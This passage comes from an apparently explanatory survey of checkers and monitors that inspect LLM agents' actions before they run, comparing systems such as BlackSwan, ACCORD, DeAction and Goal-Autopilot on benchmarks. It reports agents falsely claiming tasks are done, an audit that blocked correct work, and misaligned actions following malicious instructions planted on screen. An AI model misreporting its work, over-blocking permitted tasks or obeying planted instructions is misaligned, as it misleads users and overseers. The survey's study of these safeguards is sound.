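| One of the five recipients wrote, after the invitation went out, that they would not come or had not come | Read all messages from the five since the invitation | Priya wrote at 6:40 p.m., "Stuck at work, have fun without me", and sent nothing later about the dinner | Confirmed |
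| The payment app already holds a request for this dinner | List the user's requests since the dinner | There are none | Dismissed |
| One of the five has already paid the user in cash | Reread the same messages | Nobody mentions cash, but a cash payment need not leave a message | Deferred |

The first probe reads all the messages instead of searching for "cancel", a word that Priya never used. Her message confirms the first falsifier, so the harness withholds all five requests, including the four to people who did come. The model then redrafts the code:

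```python
guests = [p for p in recipients if p != "Priya"]
share = 120 / (len(guests) + 1)    # the user ate too
for person in guests:
    request_money(person, share)
```

This produces four requests for $24 each. The redraft needs its own test because the model could easily have made only part of the correction. If it had removed Priya but left the amount at $20, the user would have collected $80 and ended up $16 short, as with the original mistake.

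In the second round, the model writes a new claim and new falsifiers, including one that someone who wasn't invited joined the dinner. It reads the rest of the day's messages and finds no sign of an extra guest. It again defers the doubt about cash. Since no falsifier is confirmed, the model sends the four requests. If one of the guests did pay in cash, the request to that guest is still wrong.

### Choosing probes under a budget

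With 50 probes available, the model can waste a few. The choice of probe matters more when each one uses up a turn that the agent needs for the task, as in the household game. *Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) studies this situation with a system called EnvProbe.

EnvProbe's agent keeps a table of beliefs, such as "this tool is loaded" or "the key is in the kitchen". The world can change without the agent noticing, so entries go out of date. Before each action, the agent may probe one entry, which replaces the belief with the true value but takes one step. The agent can spend at most a quarter of its steps this way, or seven out of 30. EnvProbe does not test a list of falsifiers against a pending write. It decides which existing belief most deserves a fresh look, using the score

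ρ = *c* + *d* + *s* + *u*.

Each term lies between 0 and 1. Criticality (*c*) is how important the entry is to the task, and dependency (*d*) is how directly the next action relies on it. Staleness (*s*) grows with the model's estimate of the time since the last check and reaches its maximum after ten steps. Uncertainty (*u*) is one minus the model's stated confidence. The agent probes the entry with the highest score if that score is at least 1.5 and some budget remains. Otherwise it continues with the task.

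The dinner bill example, with invented values, shows how the score can go wrong. Suppose the agent has just read the invitation and is 95% sure that everyone came. It also has an old, doubtful note of the restaurant's opening hours.

| Belief | *c* | *d* | *s* | *u* | Full score | *c* + *d* only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the invitation came | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.05 | 2.05 | 2.0 |
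| The restaurant closes at 11 p.m. | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

With the full score, the agent checks the opening hours, which are irrelevant to the payment. The first two terms come from the task's structure, but the other two depend on the model's account of what it knows, and the model can be confidently wrong.

Song and Cai tested the system with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, in three simulated environments. In the environment with tools that depend on other tools, 43% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end of an episode when it used the system, compared with 31% when it probed at regular intervals. The gain was only about 4 percentage points in the two environments with places and objects, where the agent's history contains less evidence of changes. These comparisons show the benefit of choosing probes well, but they provide little evidence about whether probing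 is better than not probing.

The model's self-reports were a poor guide. In the tool environment, dropping both staleness and uncertainty raised the share of correct beliefs from 43% to 49%, while dropping criticality lowered it to 27%. Song and Cai report that 92% of the beliefs the model held with a confidence of at least 0.7 were wrong. Newer models' confidence may be more accurate, but with any model, a rule that tests only low-confidence beliefs will miss every error held with high confidence.

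More accurate beliefs did not reliably lead to more finished tasks. In the tool environment, the agent completed 20.5% of tasks with the full score and 15.9% with only *c* and *d*, a difference that could be due to chance. With only the uncertainty term removed, it completed 8.2%. Among the main methods, probing at regular intervals gave the highest completion rate in this environment, even though it produced less accurate beliefs.

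Song and Cai explain this by the steps that probes take away from the task. If a task needs *K* useful actions, the agent has *H* steps and spends *P* of them on probes, and each remaining action is useful with probability at most η, then

P(success) ≤ min(1, η(*H* − *P*) / *K*).

Suppose a task needs nine useful actions and 30% of actions are useful. With 30 steps and no probes, the limit is 1, so the formula sets no real restriction. With seven probes, the limit falls to about 0.77. A probe helps only if the corrected belief makes later actions useful enough to make up for the lost step. This tradeoff may not fully explain the 8.2%, however, because removing the uncertainty term can only lower an entry's score, which should trigger fewer probes at the same threshold.

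BlackSwan already has something like the dependency term, because it ties most falsifiers to a part of the pending code. It does not rank them. When only a few probes can be run, Song and Cai's results suggest starting with the falsifiers that would do the most damage to the task if true. In the dinner bill example, the agent would check who attended before checking details only because the model is uncertain about them.

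## Looking for refutation compared with looking for support

Most systems related to BlackSwan check whether the facts that a write depends on are in place, whereas BlackSwan looks for evidence that the write is wrong. Both approaches have a model read the same apps, so it isn't obvious that the choice between them should matter. The best available comparison is with Jiang and colleagues' ACCORD, because Oh and colleagues rebuilt it and ran it on the same tasks as their own system.

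### How ACCORD checks a write

Jiang and colleagues call a context "action-ready" for a write if it contains the function, argument values and constraints that the write needs, and nothing in it contradicts the write. A write that contradicts an overlooked fact fails the second condition.

An agent's context is often incomplete because the agent assumes what a document contains instead of opening it, or does not look beyond the functions it already knows. One agent, asked to delete a payment card across several apps, deleted it from one and never checked whether the others stored it. Overlooked facts tend to lie many steps back or deep inside a long record. In 30 failed runs of ALFWorld, a text-based household game, a script attributed 8 failures to incomplete context and 20 to overlooked facts. The script counts a failure as overlooked whenever the agent saw enough of the objects it needed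 but never picked one up, which could also result from bad planning.

When the agent proposes a write, ACCORD's checker receives the code, the history and the task. It copies the task's constraints word for word, notes which ones the history settles, and probes the apps for the rest. It then approves or rejects the write. After a rejection, ACCORD deletes the attempt from the agent's history and adds what the checker observed, or which reads the agent should make. The checker is not allowed to give the agent its own opinion, so the agent has to correct its draft against the environment.

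ACCORD looks for support in a lenient way. Its checker rejects a write only if an observation confirms that something is wrong, and it is instructed to "default to APPROVE" if it cannot tell. A strict checker would hold back a payment until it had established every condition. ACCORD's checker is also instructed to gather evidence that will "verify or refute" the agent's approach. ACCORD and BlackSwan therefore differ less in principle than the words "confirmation" and "refutation" suggest.

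### ACCORD's own results

AppWorld has 168 normal test tasks and 417 challenge tasks, which need longer sequences of actions and more coordination between apps. An agent completes a task only if the result passes all of the task's automatic tests, which average eight per task. Jiang and colleagues compared ACCORD with ReAct, the ordinary agent loop with no checker.

| Model | Normal: ReAct | Normal: ACCORD | Challenge: ReAct | Challenge: ACCORD |
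|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 63.7% | 78.0% | 42.0% | 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1% | 92.3% | 73.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4% | 81.5% | 63.1% | 69.8% |

ACCORD helped every model, but much of the gain came from its additions to the agent's prompt rather than from checking writes. It adds instructions to survey the apps before starting and to inspect contents instead of guessing them. With GPT-5-mini, these instructions alone raised completion of the challenge tasks from 42.0% to 60.4%. The checker added another 2.2 points, or about nine tasks, which could be chance. It contributed more on the normal tasks, where it accounted for 6.0 of the 14.3 points gained.

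A check that gathered no evidence lowered task completion. Jiang and colleagues adapted Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own output, to review each write before execution. GPT-5-mini's completion rate fell by 3.6 points on the normal tasks and 1.9 on the challenge tasks. The model often made a wrong assumption about the apps and then confidently rejected a write because of it.

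### Judging an action from its history

Some checkers work mainly from what the agent has already seen. *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) describes InferAct, which guesses from an agent's actions what task it is doing and compares the guess with the user's instruction. It runs only before actions the researchers marked as critical, such as pressing "Buy Now", and alerts the user if the guess doesn't match the instruction. In one example, the user wants 66-by-66-inch blackout shades and the agent has selected custom-sized ones.

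Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, built DeAction for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. A model reads the current screen and a summary of the history, predicts what the next action will do, and judges whether it serves the user's task. They tested it on 2,264 actions that people had labelled, 44% of them misaligned. With GPT-5.1 Thinking, 90% of the actions DeAction flagged were misaligned, and it caught 77% of the misaligned ones. For InferAct, which they adapted to this setting, the figures were 56% and 70%. Flagging every action would have been right 44% of the time, so InferAct's flags were only weakly informative in this test.

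More than half of the misaligned actions followed malicious instructions planted on the screen. A checker can often detect that kind of evidence without a probe. In the dinner bill example, either system might detect a cancellation the agent had read and forgotten, but neither would open a message the agent had never looked at.

### BlackSwan and ACCORD on the same tasks

Oh and colleagues ran their main comparison three times with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, both with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. The comparison included ACE, which gives the agent a playbook of strategies drawn from training tasks. The table shows the share of tasks each system completed.

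| System | Normal, thinking on | Normal, thinking off | Challenge, thinking on | Challenge, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 72.4% | 70.0% | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| ACE | 80.2% | 74.2% | 65.5% | 56.3% |
| ACCORD, as published | 81.5% | not reported | 69.8% | not reported |
| ACCORD, as rebuilt | 79.4% | 76.2% | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| BlackSwan | 88.3% | 84.1% | 84.7% | 81.5% |

With thinking on, BlackSwan completed about 353 of the 417 challenge tasks, while the rebuilt ACCORD completed about 265. The standard deviation between runs was under two points for both, so chance cannot explain the gap. BlackSwan's score also fell much less than the others' from the normal tasks to the challenge tasks. Thinking made little difference to BlackSwan, and even without it, BlackSwan beat every other system with thinking on.

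Jiang and colleagues had not released their code, so Oh and colleagues had to guess several details of ACCORD, including its base prompt and how many times it may reject a write. A poor reconstruction would make BlackSwan look better by comparison, but similar gains over the ReAct baselines suggest that this one is reasonably faithful. On the challenge tasks, the published ACCORD gained 6.7 points over its baseline, and the rebuilt one gained 5.1 over a lower baseline.

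### One worked example or three

In the preprint's main table, the rebuilt ACCORD completes 55.0% of the challenge tasks with thinking off. The 69.3% score listed for it beside a later ablation at first looks like a mistake.

The appendix explains the difference. Oh and colleagues' prompt for ACCORD includes three demonstrations, which are worked examples of solved tasks. ACCORD scored 69.3% with all three, but 55.0% in the main table, where every system got one. With thinking on, it scored 71.9% with three and 63.5% with one. The published ACCORD paper does not state how many demonstrations it used. Three seems the better guess for the challenge tasks, since 71.9% is much closer to the published 69.8%, but one came closer on the normal tasks.

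BlackSwan's lead over ACCORD depends on how many demonstrations ACCORD gets. With thinking on, BlackSwan's 84.7% is 21 points above ACCORD with one demonstration and 13 points above ACCORD with three. With thinking off, BlackSwan's score varied by about three points between zero and three demonstrations. With none, it beat every baseline with three by at least 9.3 points. A lead of about 9 to 13 points is therefore a fairer estimate than the 21 to 27 points that the main table shows over the rebuilt ACCORD.

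Even that lead comes from the whole system, which includes the documentation rule, the table of the task's words and the final check for unfinished work. The system also allows 50 probes per check, while the rebuilt ACCORD allows five rounds of observation, and the two start from different base prompts. Any of these differences could matter more than whether the model looks for support or refutation.

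### Other models and other environments

Oh and colleagues repeated the AppWorld comparison with four more models, running each system once. These are the results on the challenge tasks.

| Model | ReAct | ACCORD, as rebuilt | BlackSwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.2% | 8.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.8% | 13.7% | 34.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.0% | 63.1% | 73.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77.5% | 76.7% | 83.5% |

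BlackSwan helped all four models, whereas the rebuilt ACCORD helped only MiniMax M2.7. Small models may be poor judges of whether a write has the support it needs, but that can't explain why ACCORD didn't help GLM-5.3-Flash, the best performer here. BlackSwan also helped GLM-5.3-Flash the least, by six points or about 25 tasks, so it may help less when an agent already makes few mistakes. Oh and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models, so how much BlackSwan would help them is unknown.

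On WebShop's 500 test tasks, BlackSwan bought a fully correct product 50.8% of the time, compared with 38.1% for the same agent without the checks. Some of that gain may come from hints in the checking prompts, which explain how the shop works and state that every task was written for a product in its catalogue. The agent's starting prompt lacks this information, which is useful when a search finds nothing.

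The ALFWorld results are almost uninformative, because ReAct already succeeded in 98.8% of games and BlackSwan in 99.5%. Oh and colleagues list 99.3% for ACCORD, but Jiang and colleagues report 88.1% with the same model, against 80.7% for their own ReAct agent. The two teams must have set up the game differently. In this game, ACCORD's checker writes a report on the state of the house before each action instead of giving a verdict, and the agent then chooses its action again.

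All three environments are simulations, which probably favours any method that searches for evidence. Benchmark designers usually put the deciding fact somewhere the agent can read it, because otherwise no agent could reliably pass, but a real inbox may not contain that fact. Every comparison between BlackSwan and another system also comes from a single preprint by BlackSwan's designers.

### Is a falsifier only a negated precondition?

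A sceptic could argue that BlackSwan only negates ACCORD's question. Checking that every dinner guest came is the same test as looking for one who did not. On this view, a good checker should give the same result with either question, and BlackSwan's lead must come from its other features.

The logic is sound if a condition is already on the list and the checker can fully settle it. It doesn't determine which conditions the model lists or what it accepts as an answer. For example, in one of Oh and colleagues' worked cases, a user asks whether they have returned a crescent wrench this month or last. The agent searches the names of the returned items for "crescent wrench", finds none, and prepares to answer no.

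ACCORD's checker goes through the returned items again, finds a "Craftsman 8-Inch Adjustable Wrench", and approves the agent's answer of no because the name does not contain "crescent". For the same item, BlackSwan's model generates the falsifier that an adjustable wrench is a kind of crescent wrench. It then searches the shop's catalogue, which lists the product's type as "crescent wrench", and the agent changes its answer to yes. Logically, both checkers were testing whether any returned item was a crescent wrench, but ACCORD's checker used the agent's method of recognising one.

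Oh and colleagues chose that case to illustrate their argument, so it shows only that the difference can occur. Their ablation is a better test. They ran four versions of BlackSwan on the challenge tasks with thinking off. The versions differed in whether the model looked for ways the write could be wrong or for what the write required to be true, and in whether it listed these before testing or came up with them as it went along, without writing them out.

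| Question | List written before testing | No written list | Gain from writing the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| How could this write be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% | 8.9 points |
| What does this write require? | 76.0% | 72.6% | 3.4 points |
| Gain from asking how it could be wrong | 5.6 points | 0.1 points | |

The sceptic is right when there is no written list, since the difference of 0.1 points is less than one of the 417 tasks. With a written list, agents that looked for refutation completed about 23 more tasks than agents that looked for support. That gap should not have appeared if the two questions had produced lists that simply negated each other.

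A plausible explanation is that the question changes what the model writes down. A model asked what a payment requires may list the amount and the names, which it has just looked up. It has more reason to mention somebody who cancelled if it is asked how the payment could be wrong. If the model never has to write a list, it may make the same easy checks whichever question it gets.

The ablation cannot establish that explanation, and Oh and colleagues give no spread for its four scores. In the main comparison, BlackSwan's score without thinking had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. If each version here varied as much over three runs, the 5.6-point difference would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, so it is probably real. The claim that refutation helps only with a written list depends on the difference between 5.6 and 0.1, which would have a standard error of about 3.3 points and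 could more easily be due to chance.

A cleaner experiment would take BlackSwan's lists, rewrite each falsifier as a precondition, and run both versions through the same tests. If the scores were equal, the choice between seeking refutation and seeking support would matter only when the model writes the list. If they still differed, that choice would also affect how the model searches for evidence or judges what it finds.

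The weakest of the four versions looks for support and writes nothing down in advance, yet it completes 72.6% of the tasks, compared with 48.0% for ReAct in the main table. The comparison is rough because the number of demonstrations in the ablation is unknown, and extra demonstrations help ReAct. Even so, most of BlackSwan's improvement over an unchecked agent seems to come from features that all four versions share, with a smaller but useful part coming from looking for refutation rather than support.

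### Which side has to prove its case

Oh and colleagues compared how BlackSwan and ACCORD behaved, and they offer another explanation for BlackSwan's lead. ACCORD approves a write unless somebody can show that it is wrong, whereas BlackSwan, they argue, requires the write to be justified before it runs.

| Measure | ACCORD, as rebuilt | BlackSwan |
|---|---|---|
| New reads per check, in completed tasks | 0.33 | 0.76 |
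| New reads per check, in failed tasks | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Failed tasks in which no check read the app where the error was | 53.1% | 11.3% |
| Checked actions rejected | 8.4% | 54.4% |
| Final action rejected, in failed tasks | 1.8% | 20.7% |
| Final action rejected, in completed tasks | 4.1% | 2.9% |

BlackSwan made more new reads (reads the agent had not already made) when a task was going badly, while ACCORD made slightly fewer. In over half of ACCORD's failures, the checker never looked in the app where the error was.

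The two systems' behaviour fits this explanation better than their rules do. Neither system requires proof that a write is correct, since deferred doubts do not block a write in BlackSwan. BlackSwan's model must give a verdict on each item of a specific list, which appears to make it search harder.

The large difference in rejections is ambiguous by itself. An agent that completes 58% of its tasks unaided is unlikely to be wrong in half of its writes, so BlackSwan probably rejected some correct steps. Repeated redrafts of a few difficult steps may also raise the rejection rate.

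Rejections of the final action, in which the agent declares a task finished, are more informative. BlackSwan rejected it about seven times as often in failed tasks as in completed ones. ACCORD did worse, rejecting it more often in completed tasks than in failed ones. This comparison can slightly understate the value of ACCORD's objections, because a good objection can lead the agent to repair its work, and the task then counts as completed. BlackSwan still let the agent finish without rejecting the final action in about four out of five failed tasks.

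### What the checks cost

Each check sends the agent's long history back to the model, often several times. Oh and colleagues measured the number of tokens (word fragments) the model generated and a price that also covers the tokens it read. Across these two measures, BlackSwan's figures were 1.5 to 9.4 times ReAct's on Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3-4B and MiniMax M2.7, and it completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many of the challenge tasks. With GLM-5.3-Flash, its figures were 5.2 and 8.9 times ReAct's, and it completed only 1.08 times as many tasks.

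Dividing the extra cost by the extra completions makes the models easier to compare. The costs below are for the challenge tasks with thinking on. They use the same price per token for every model, so they reflect how much text each system used, not what a customer would pay.

| Model | ReAct, per task | BlackSwan, per task | Extra tasks completed per 100 | Cost of each extra completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
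| Qwen3-4B | $0.15 | $0.36 | 15.4 | $1.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | $0.05 | $0.45 | 26.3 | $1.52 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | $0.05 | $0.30 | 20.9 | $1.19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.04 | $0.36 | 6.0 | $5.37 |

The rebuilt ACCORD cost only $0.13 per task on Qwen3.5-27B, but it completed so few extra tasks that each one cost $1.63. BlackSwan's checks cost no more per extra completed task than ACCORD's on that model. They become poor value when the agent already completes most of its tasks, unless the mistakes they prevent are expensive.

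More than nine-tenths of BlackSwan's cost on Qwen3.5-27B comes from input text, much of it history the model has already read. The calculation applies the full rate each time, but a server can often cache the repeated text, and a deployment that did this could cost much less than the table's figure. Turning thinking off saves comparatively little. It lowers the cost per task from $0.45 to $0.37, but also lowers the completion rate from 84.7% to 81.5%.

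## Checkers that run as ordinary code

Most of BlackSwan's overhead comes from sending the agent's history back to a language model. Ordinary code can find some errors by comparing a proposed action with files on disk or records in a database. Such a check usually takes milliseconds, but it covers only conditions that someone has stated exactly, so it misses many of the ways a payment can be wrong.

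### Three checks on a shell command

Coding agents do much of their work through shell commands, lines of text that start a program and set its options. In *Look Before You Leap*, Asaad Althoubi tests a verifier that inspects each command before it runs. Given `grep -r dinner notes`, which searches every file in the folder `notes` for the word "dinner", the verifier checks that the line is well formed, that a program called `grep` exists on the computer, and that `-r` is one of its options.

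| Check | Method | Errors of this kind caught | Valid commands wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Run the shell's own parser without executing the command (`bash -n`) | 100% | 0 of 1,986 |
| Program exists | Look up its name among the installed programs (`which`) | 100% | 0 of 1,986 |
| Flags are valid | Compare each flag with a list extracted from the program's help text and manual | 91.6% | 198 of 1,986 |

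The benchmark has 9,930 commands for 482 programs. A fifth of the commands are valid examples from tldr, a public collection of command-line examples. Althoubi made the rest by breaking valid commands, giving equal numbers of them a nonexistent program, malformed syntax, an invalid long flag such as `--recursvie`, or an invalid short flag. The verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The median check took 2.55 milliseconds. The first check of a program can take almost three seconds because the verifier has to read the help text, but it then keeps the list of flags for later checks.

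These figures are a weak guide to how the verifier would perform with a real agent. Althoubi used `bash -n`, `which` and extracted flag lists to confirm that the broken commands were broken. The verifier uses the same tools, so its perfect scores on syntax and missing programs were almost guaranteed. The 95.8% is also an average over four equally common types of error, and an agent's errors may be distributed very differently. The paper's only sample from a real model contains 42 commands, all valid.

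### Which failures should block a command

The syntax and program checks are exact, because they test the property that makes a command invalid. Together they caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones. The flag check is approximate, because its list of flags may be incomplete. It caused every false positive, each time by rejecting a real flag that the verifier had failed to extract. For instance, `grep` accepts the British spelling `--colour`, but a verifier that had found only `--color` would reject it.

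False positives matter more when errors are rare. Four-fifths of the benchmark's commands are invalid, so 97.5% of the verifier's flags were correct. Suppose only 5% of an agent's commands are invalid, with the same mix of errors. Out of 1,000 commands, the verifier would flag about 48 of the 50 invalid ones and 95 of the 950 valid ones. If every flagged command were blocked, about two-thirds of the blocked commands would be valid.

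Althoubi therefore proposes a gate with two tiers. It blocks any command that fails an exact check, but if a flag is only doubtful, it lets the command run and warns the agent. The gate does not warn about flags with one dash and several letters, such as `-xzf`, which could be one flag or three. This exception lowers false alarms from 10.0% to 7.0% of valid commands. It did not reduce the number of errors caught, but only because none of the benchmark's broken flags had that form. For example, the gate would not flag `find . -nmae`, a misspelling of `-name`.

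With the invented 5% error rate, the gate would correctly block 25 commands out of 1,000. It would also give about 90 warnings, of which 23 would be right. An agent might well learn to ignore warnings that are wrong three times out of four. *CARE* (2026), another verifier for shell commands, settles most commands with code but has a language model judge the borderline ones.

Even the exact checks can be wrong outside the benchmark. `which` doesn't find aliases (shortcuts that users define), and `bash -n` rejects an incomplete fragment that the agent means to finish on the next line. Althoubi recommends that a deployed gate abstain in such cases.

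The exact checks also tend to catch errors that do little harm. If a program doesn't exist, the shell prints an error and the agent can try again. Checking first helps mainly when a line contains several commands, because the earlier ones may take effect before a later one fails.

### Edits that land in the wrong place

Code edits can fail silently much more easily. Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 10 to 12, but another program adds a line at the top before the agent makes the edit. The edit then overwrites the wrong three lines, and the edit tool reports success.

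Althoubi took 640 edits to 224 Python files and defined the correct final version of each file in advance. Althoubi then expressed each edit in several formats and simulated changes to the file, such as new lines above the target or different indentation. An edit could succeed, fail cleanly by not applying, or fail silently by changing the wrong code.

| How the edit identifies its target | Correct after the file changed | Silent failures |
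|---|---|---|
| Quotes the old code, which must match exactly | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotes the old code, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quotes the old code, accepting a close match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Gives line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

The 99.1% is the rate after a shift of a single line. A program can compare quoted code with the file, but a line number gives it nothing to compare. Naming the function to replace is also risky, because even in unchanged files, 12.7% of those edits change a different function with the same name.

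Quoting the old code isn't enough by itself. If the quoted text appears twice and the program takes the first match, exact matching fails silently in 2.0% of trials. When one edit changes two places, the silent failure rate of close matching rises from 2.3% to 39.3% because each quotation is shorter.

Althoubi also built Robust-Apply, an applier that rejects an edit when it finds no clear match. It first looks for a unique match, either exact or ignoring spacing. If there is none, it accepts the closest match only if its similarity is at least 0.90 and exceeds that of the second-closest by at least 0.20. Robust-Apply made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it correctly applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for ordinary close matching.

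Payment requests can have the same weakness. Code that requests money from `contacts[3]` can send the request to the wrong person if the list changes. If the agent also passes the name it expects to find there, a program can compare that name with the one in the list and refuse the request if they differ.

Neither verifier can check whether the agent chose the right action. A valid command can delete the wrong folder, and an edit made in the intended place can still introduce a mistake.

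### Falsifiers for the dinner bill, in code

Some falsifiers that concern the meaning of an action can still be written as code. Each function below returns true if its falsifier holds. Amounts are in cents.

```python
def shares_do_not_add_up(requests, own_share, bill):
    total = own_share + sum(r.amount for r in requests)
    return abs(total - bill) > len(requests)    # allows for rounding

def recipient_declined(requests, invitation):
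    return any(invitation.reply[r.person] == "declined" for r in requests)

def already_asked(requests, pending, dinner_time):
    return any(old.person == r.person and old.time > dinner_time
               for old in pending for r in requests)
```

The first function is close to exact, since an equal split that doesn't add up to the bill is wrong. The other two should only produce warnings, because somebody who declined may have come anyway, and an earlier request may have been for a taxi.

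Suppose that Priya, who missed the dinner, had accepted the invitation and never changed her reply. The functions then give these results:

| Draft | Shares do not add up | Recipient declined | Already asked | Is the draft correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five requests for $20 | False | False | False | No |
| Four requests for $20, without Priya | True | False | False | No |
| Four requests for $24, without Priya | False | False | False | Yes |

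The code catches the half-finished correction in the second row but misses the original mistake. The falsifier that would catch it is "one of the recipients wrote that they would not come", and no short function can test for that. A search for the phrase "without me" finds Priya's message, but it also finds "Don't start without me" from a guest who was running late. A longer list of phrases would fix some of these search errors and introduce others.

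Code can still do part of the work by fetching the recipients' messages for a language model to read.

### Rules that read the records

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call a rule "state-decidable" if code can settle it from the proposed call and the current database. They write such a gate as

g(tool, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}.

Reddy and colleagues tested four gates on a simulated airline's customer-service desk, where the tools carry out any well-formed request even if the airline's policy forbids it. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without any tool raising an error. The gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a larger replication with new random seeds. With GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not replicate that result.

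One gate, which rejects cancellations that break the fare rules, accounted for almost all of the improvement with GPT-4o mini. All 161 of its rejections were correct, but only 5% of another gate's rejections were. A deterministic check can be wrong nearly every time it blocks something, so whoever deploys one has to measure how often that happens.

On tasks where a gate blocked a forbidden write, the agent still failed about two-thirds of its attempts. The gates also added little in a retail benchmark whose tools already refuse forbidden requests.

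### Seven microseconds, and little to show for it

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) describes a monitor that needs less computation. It reads only the text that the agent and its tools have already produced, and it withholds the agent's answer instead of blocking a write. One rule fires at the second tool error, and another fires if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. The monitor takes a median of 7 microseconds per run, while the language model takes a median of 3.6 seconds.

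Withholding answers always reduces the number of wrong ones, so a monitor should be compared with withholding the same number at random. Gurram ran GPT-4o mini on the same tasks with and without the monitor and scored 475 of them against what the tools should have returned. The monitor withheld 186 answers. The unmonitored agent got 100 of those tasks wrong, but it got about 70% of all the tasks wrong, so 186 chosen at random would have included about 130 wrong ones.

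Some of that shortfall may come from variation between the two sets of runs, so the monitor may not be worse than chance, but the experiment provides no evidence that it is better. In earlier versions of the paper, Gurram scored answers against task descriptions and reported a benefit, but has since withdrawn that claim. The rule about unsupported numbers did especially badly, partly because it treated list numbering as numbers that needed a source.

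Gurram also changed one argument in the agent's first tool call to a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester instead of London. This raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5% across 1,085 pairs of runs. The monitor's error rule fired on 3.2% of the corrupted runs it examined and on 3.5% of the same tasks without corruption. The rule could hardly have detected the change, because requesting the weather for the wrong city raises no error.

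A rule could compare the city in the call with the city in the user's request. Gurram tried a similar check on recorded runs, and it separated the corrupted runs from the others, though partly because of how the test was built. The approach works when the user names the city. If the user asks to split the dinner bill "among the attendees" without naming them, the rule has no names to compare with the call.

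### Rules that fit the test too well

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows how a rule can look perfect on a benchmark and then do badly on a real agent. The setting is a simulated refund desk, where a script always follows the correct procedure and a second program inserts one fault at a time into its runs. This produced 300 faulty runs of six kinds, and Mohammadi added 100 clean ones.

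Eight rules check the runs. One flags a refund if no successful eligibility check came before it, and another flags a refund that differs from the authorised amount by a cent or more. The rules caught all 200 faults of four kinds and raised no false alarms, but they missed every fault of two other kinds. In one, the agent looks up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. In the other, it adds an invented promise to its reply, such as saying that a replacement is already on its way.

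Mohammadi then wrote a ninth rule that requires the script's exact sequence of steps. It caught all 50 redundant lookups and still raised no false alarms on the clean runs. But when a language model handled 60 refund requests, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that had passed the original checks. Most of the 27 had escalated a case to a human more than once, and 17 had done so without first checking eligibility, but all 27 ended in the right refund or escalation. The ninth rule fitted the benchmark because it copied the script that had generated the correct runs.

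A 14-billion-parameter language model instructed to check every step also caught all 50 redundant lookups without flagging any clean run, but it caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises. It took 10.4 seconds per run, while the time for the rules rounds to zero.

Code has a clearer advantage in repeatability. Mohammadi updated the software that serves a model, then reran the same prompts on the same model with the setting that normally removes randomness. The judge that read every step changed its verdict on 8 of 400 runs, compared with 111 for a judge that read only the final reply. An operator who wants to know why a payment was blocked last month can rerun a rule and get the same answer, but may not be able to do that with a model.

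### Gates before "done"

A check can also test the agent's claim that it has finished. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) describes a system for agents that work without supervision. A language model first turns the user's goal into a series of states, each with an executable gate, such as a command that runs a set of tests. The agent can report "done" only if every gate on its path has run and passed.

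The guarantee rests on a short argument. If passing each gate proves its condition *g*, and the conditions together imply the goal *G*,

(*g*₁ and *g*₂ and … and *g*ₙ) implies *G*,

then an agent that reports "done" has met the goal. Code can make sure that the gates run, but the implication depends on the model that wrote them. In an early experiment, the user asked for a file called `hello.py` and a weaker model wrote gates for `hellopy.py`. The agent passed those gates and reported success, although it had not done what the user asked.

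Deng added a 61-line script that compares the plan with the user's words before work begins. One of its checks requires every Python filename in the goal to appear in the plan. A language model then reviews the plans that the script passes. In a pilot, this audit stopped 7 of 35 runs that would have produced correct work.

In the main experiment, the system falsely reported success in 0.95% of 1,050 runs, compared with 25.05% for StateFlow, a similar system that doesn't require gates to pass. But it stopped without finishing in 928 runs, and it solved none of the tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source software. On the smaller programming tasks, where it completed some work, its advantage in false reports was small enough to be due to chance.

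The audit caused 866 of those 928 stops, before the agent had taken any action. The rate of false success was therefore low much more because the audit kept plans from starting than because the gates caught bad work. Deng argues that a user can recover more easily from an honest stop than from a wrong result that looks finished. That is reasonable for an agent working overnight, but here the audit prevented the agent from attempting most of the work.

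## Comparing predictions with results as a plan unfolds

The result of one step can also be evidence about later steps. If an agent has planned ahead and recorded what it expects to see, an unexpected result at the second step may show that the third rests on a false belief, and the agent can then drop the third step before running it. BlackSwan needs this comparison less because it drafts one action at a time and tests each write in advance, but systems that commit to longer plans often depend on it.

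### The loop

The procedure has five parts: predict, act, compare, discard the remaining plan if the comparison fails, and revise.

```
plan = steps from here to the goal
while plan has steps left:
    step = take the next step off plan
    predicted = what should follow if the agent's beliefs are right
    observed = the result of running step
    if observed contradicts predicted:
        discard the rest of plan
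        revise the beliefs
        plan = new steps from the current state
```

In this invented version of the dinner bill, the agent still believes that all five guests came, and it happens to ask Priya first.

| Step | Prediction | Result | Rest of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the receipt | It shows one bill from last night | One bill for $120 | Continues |
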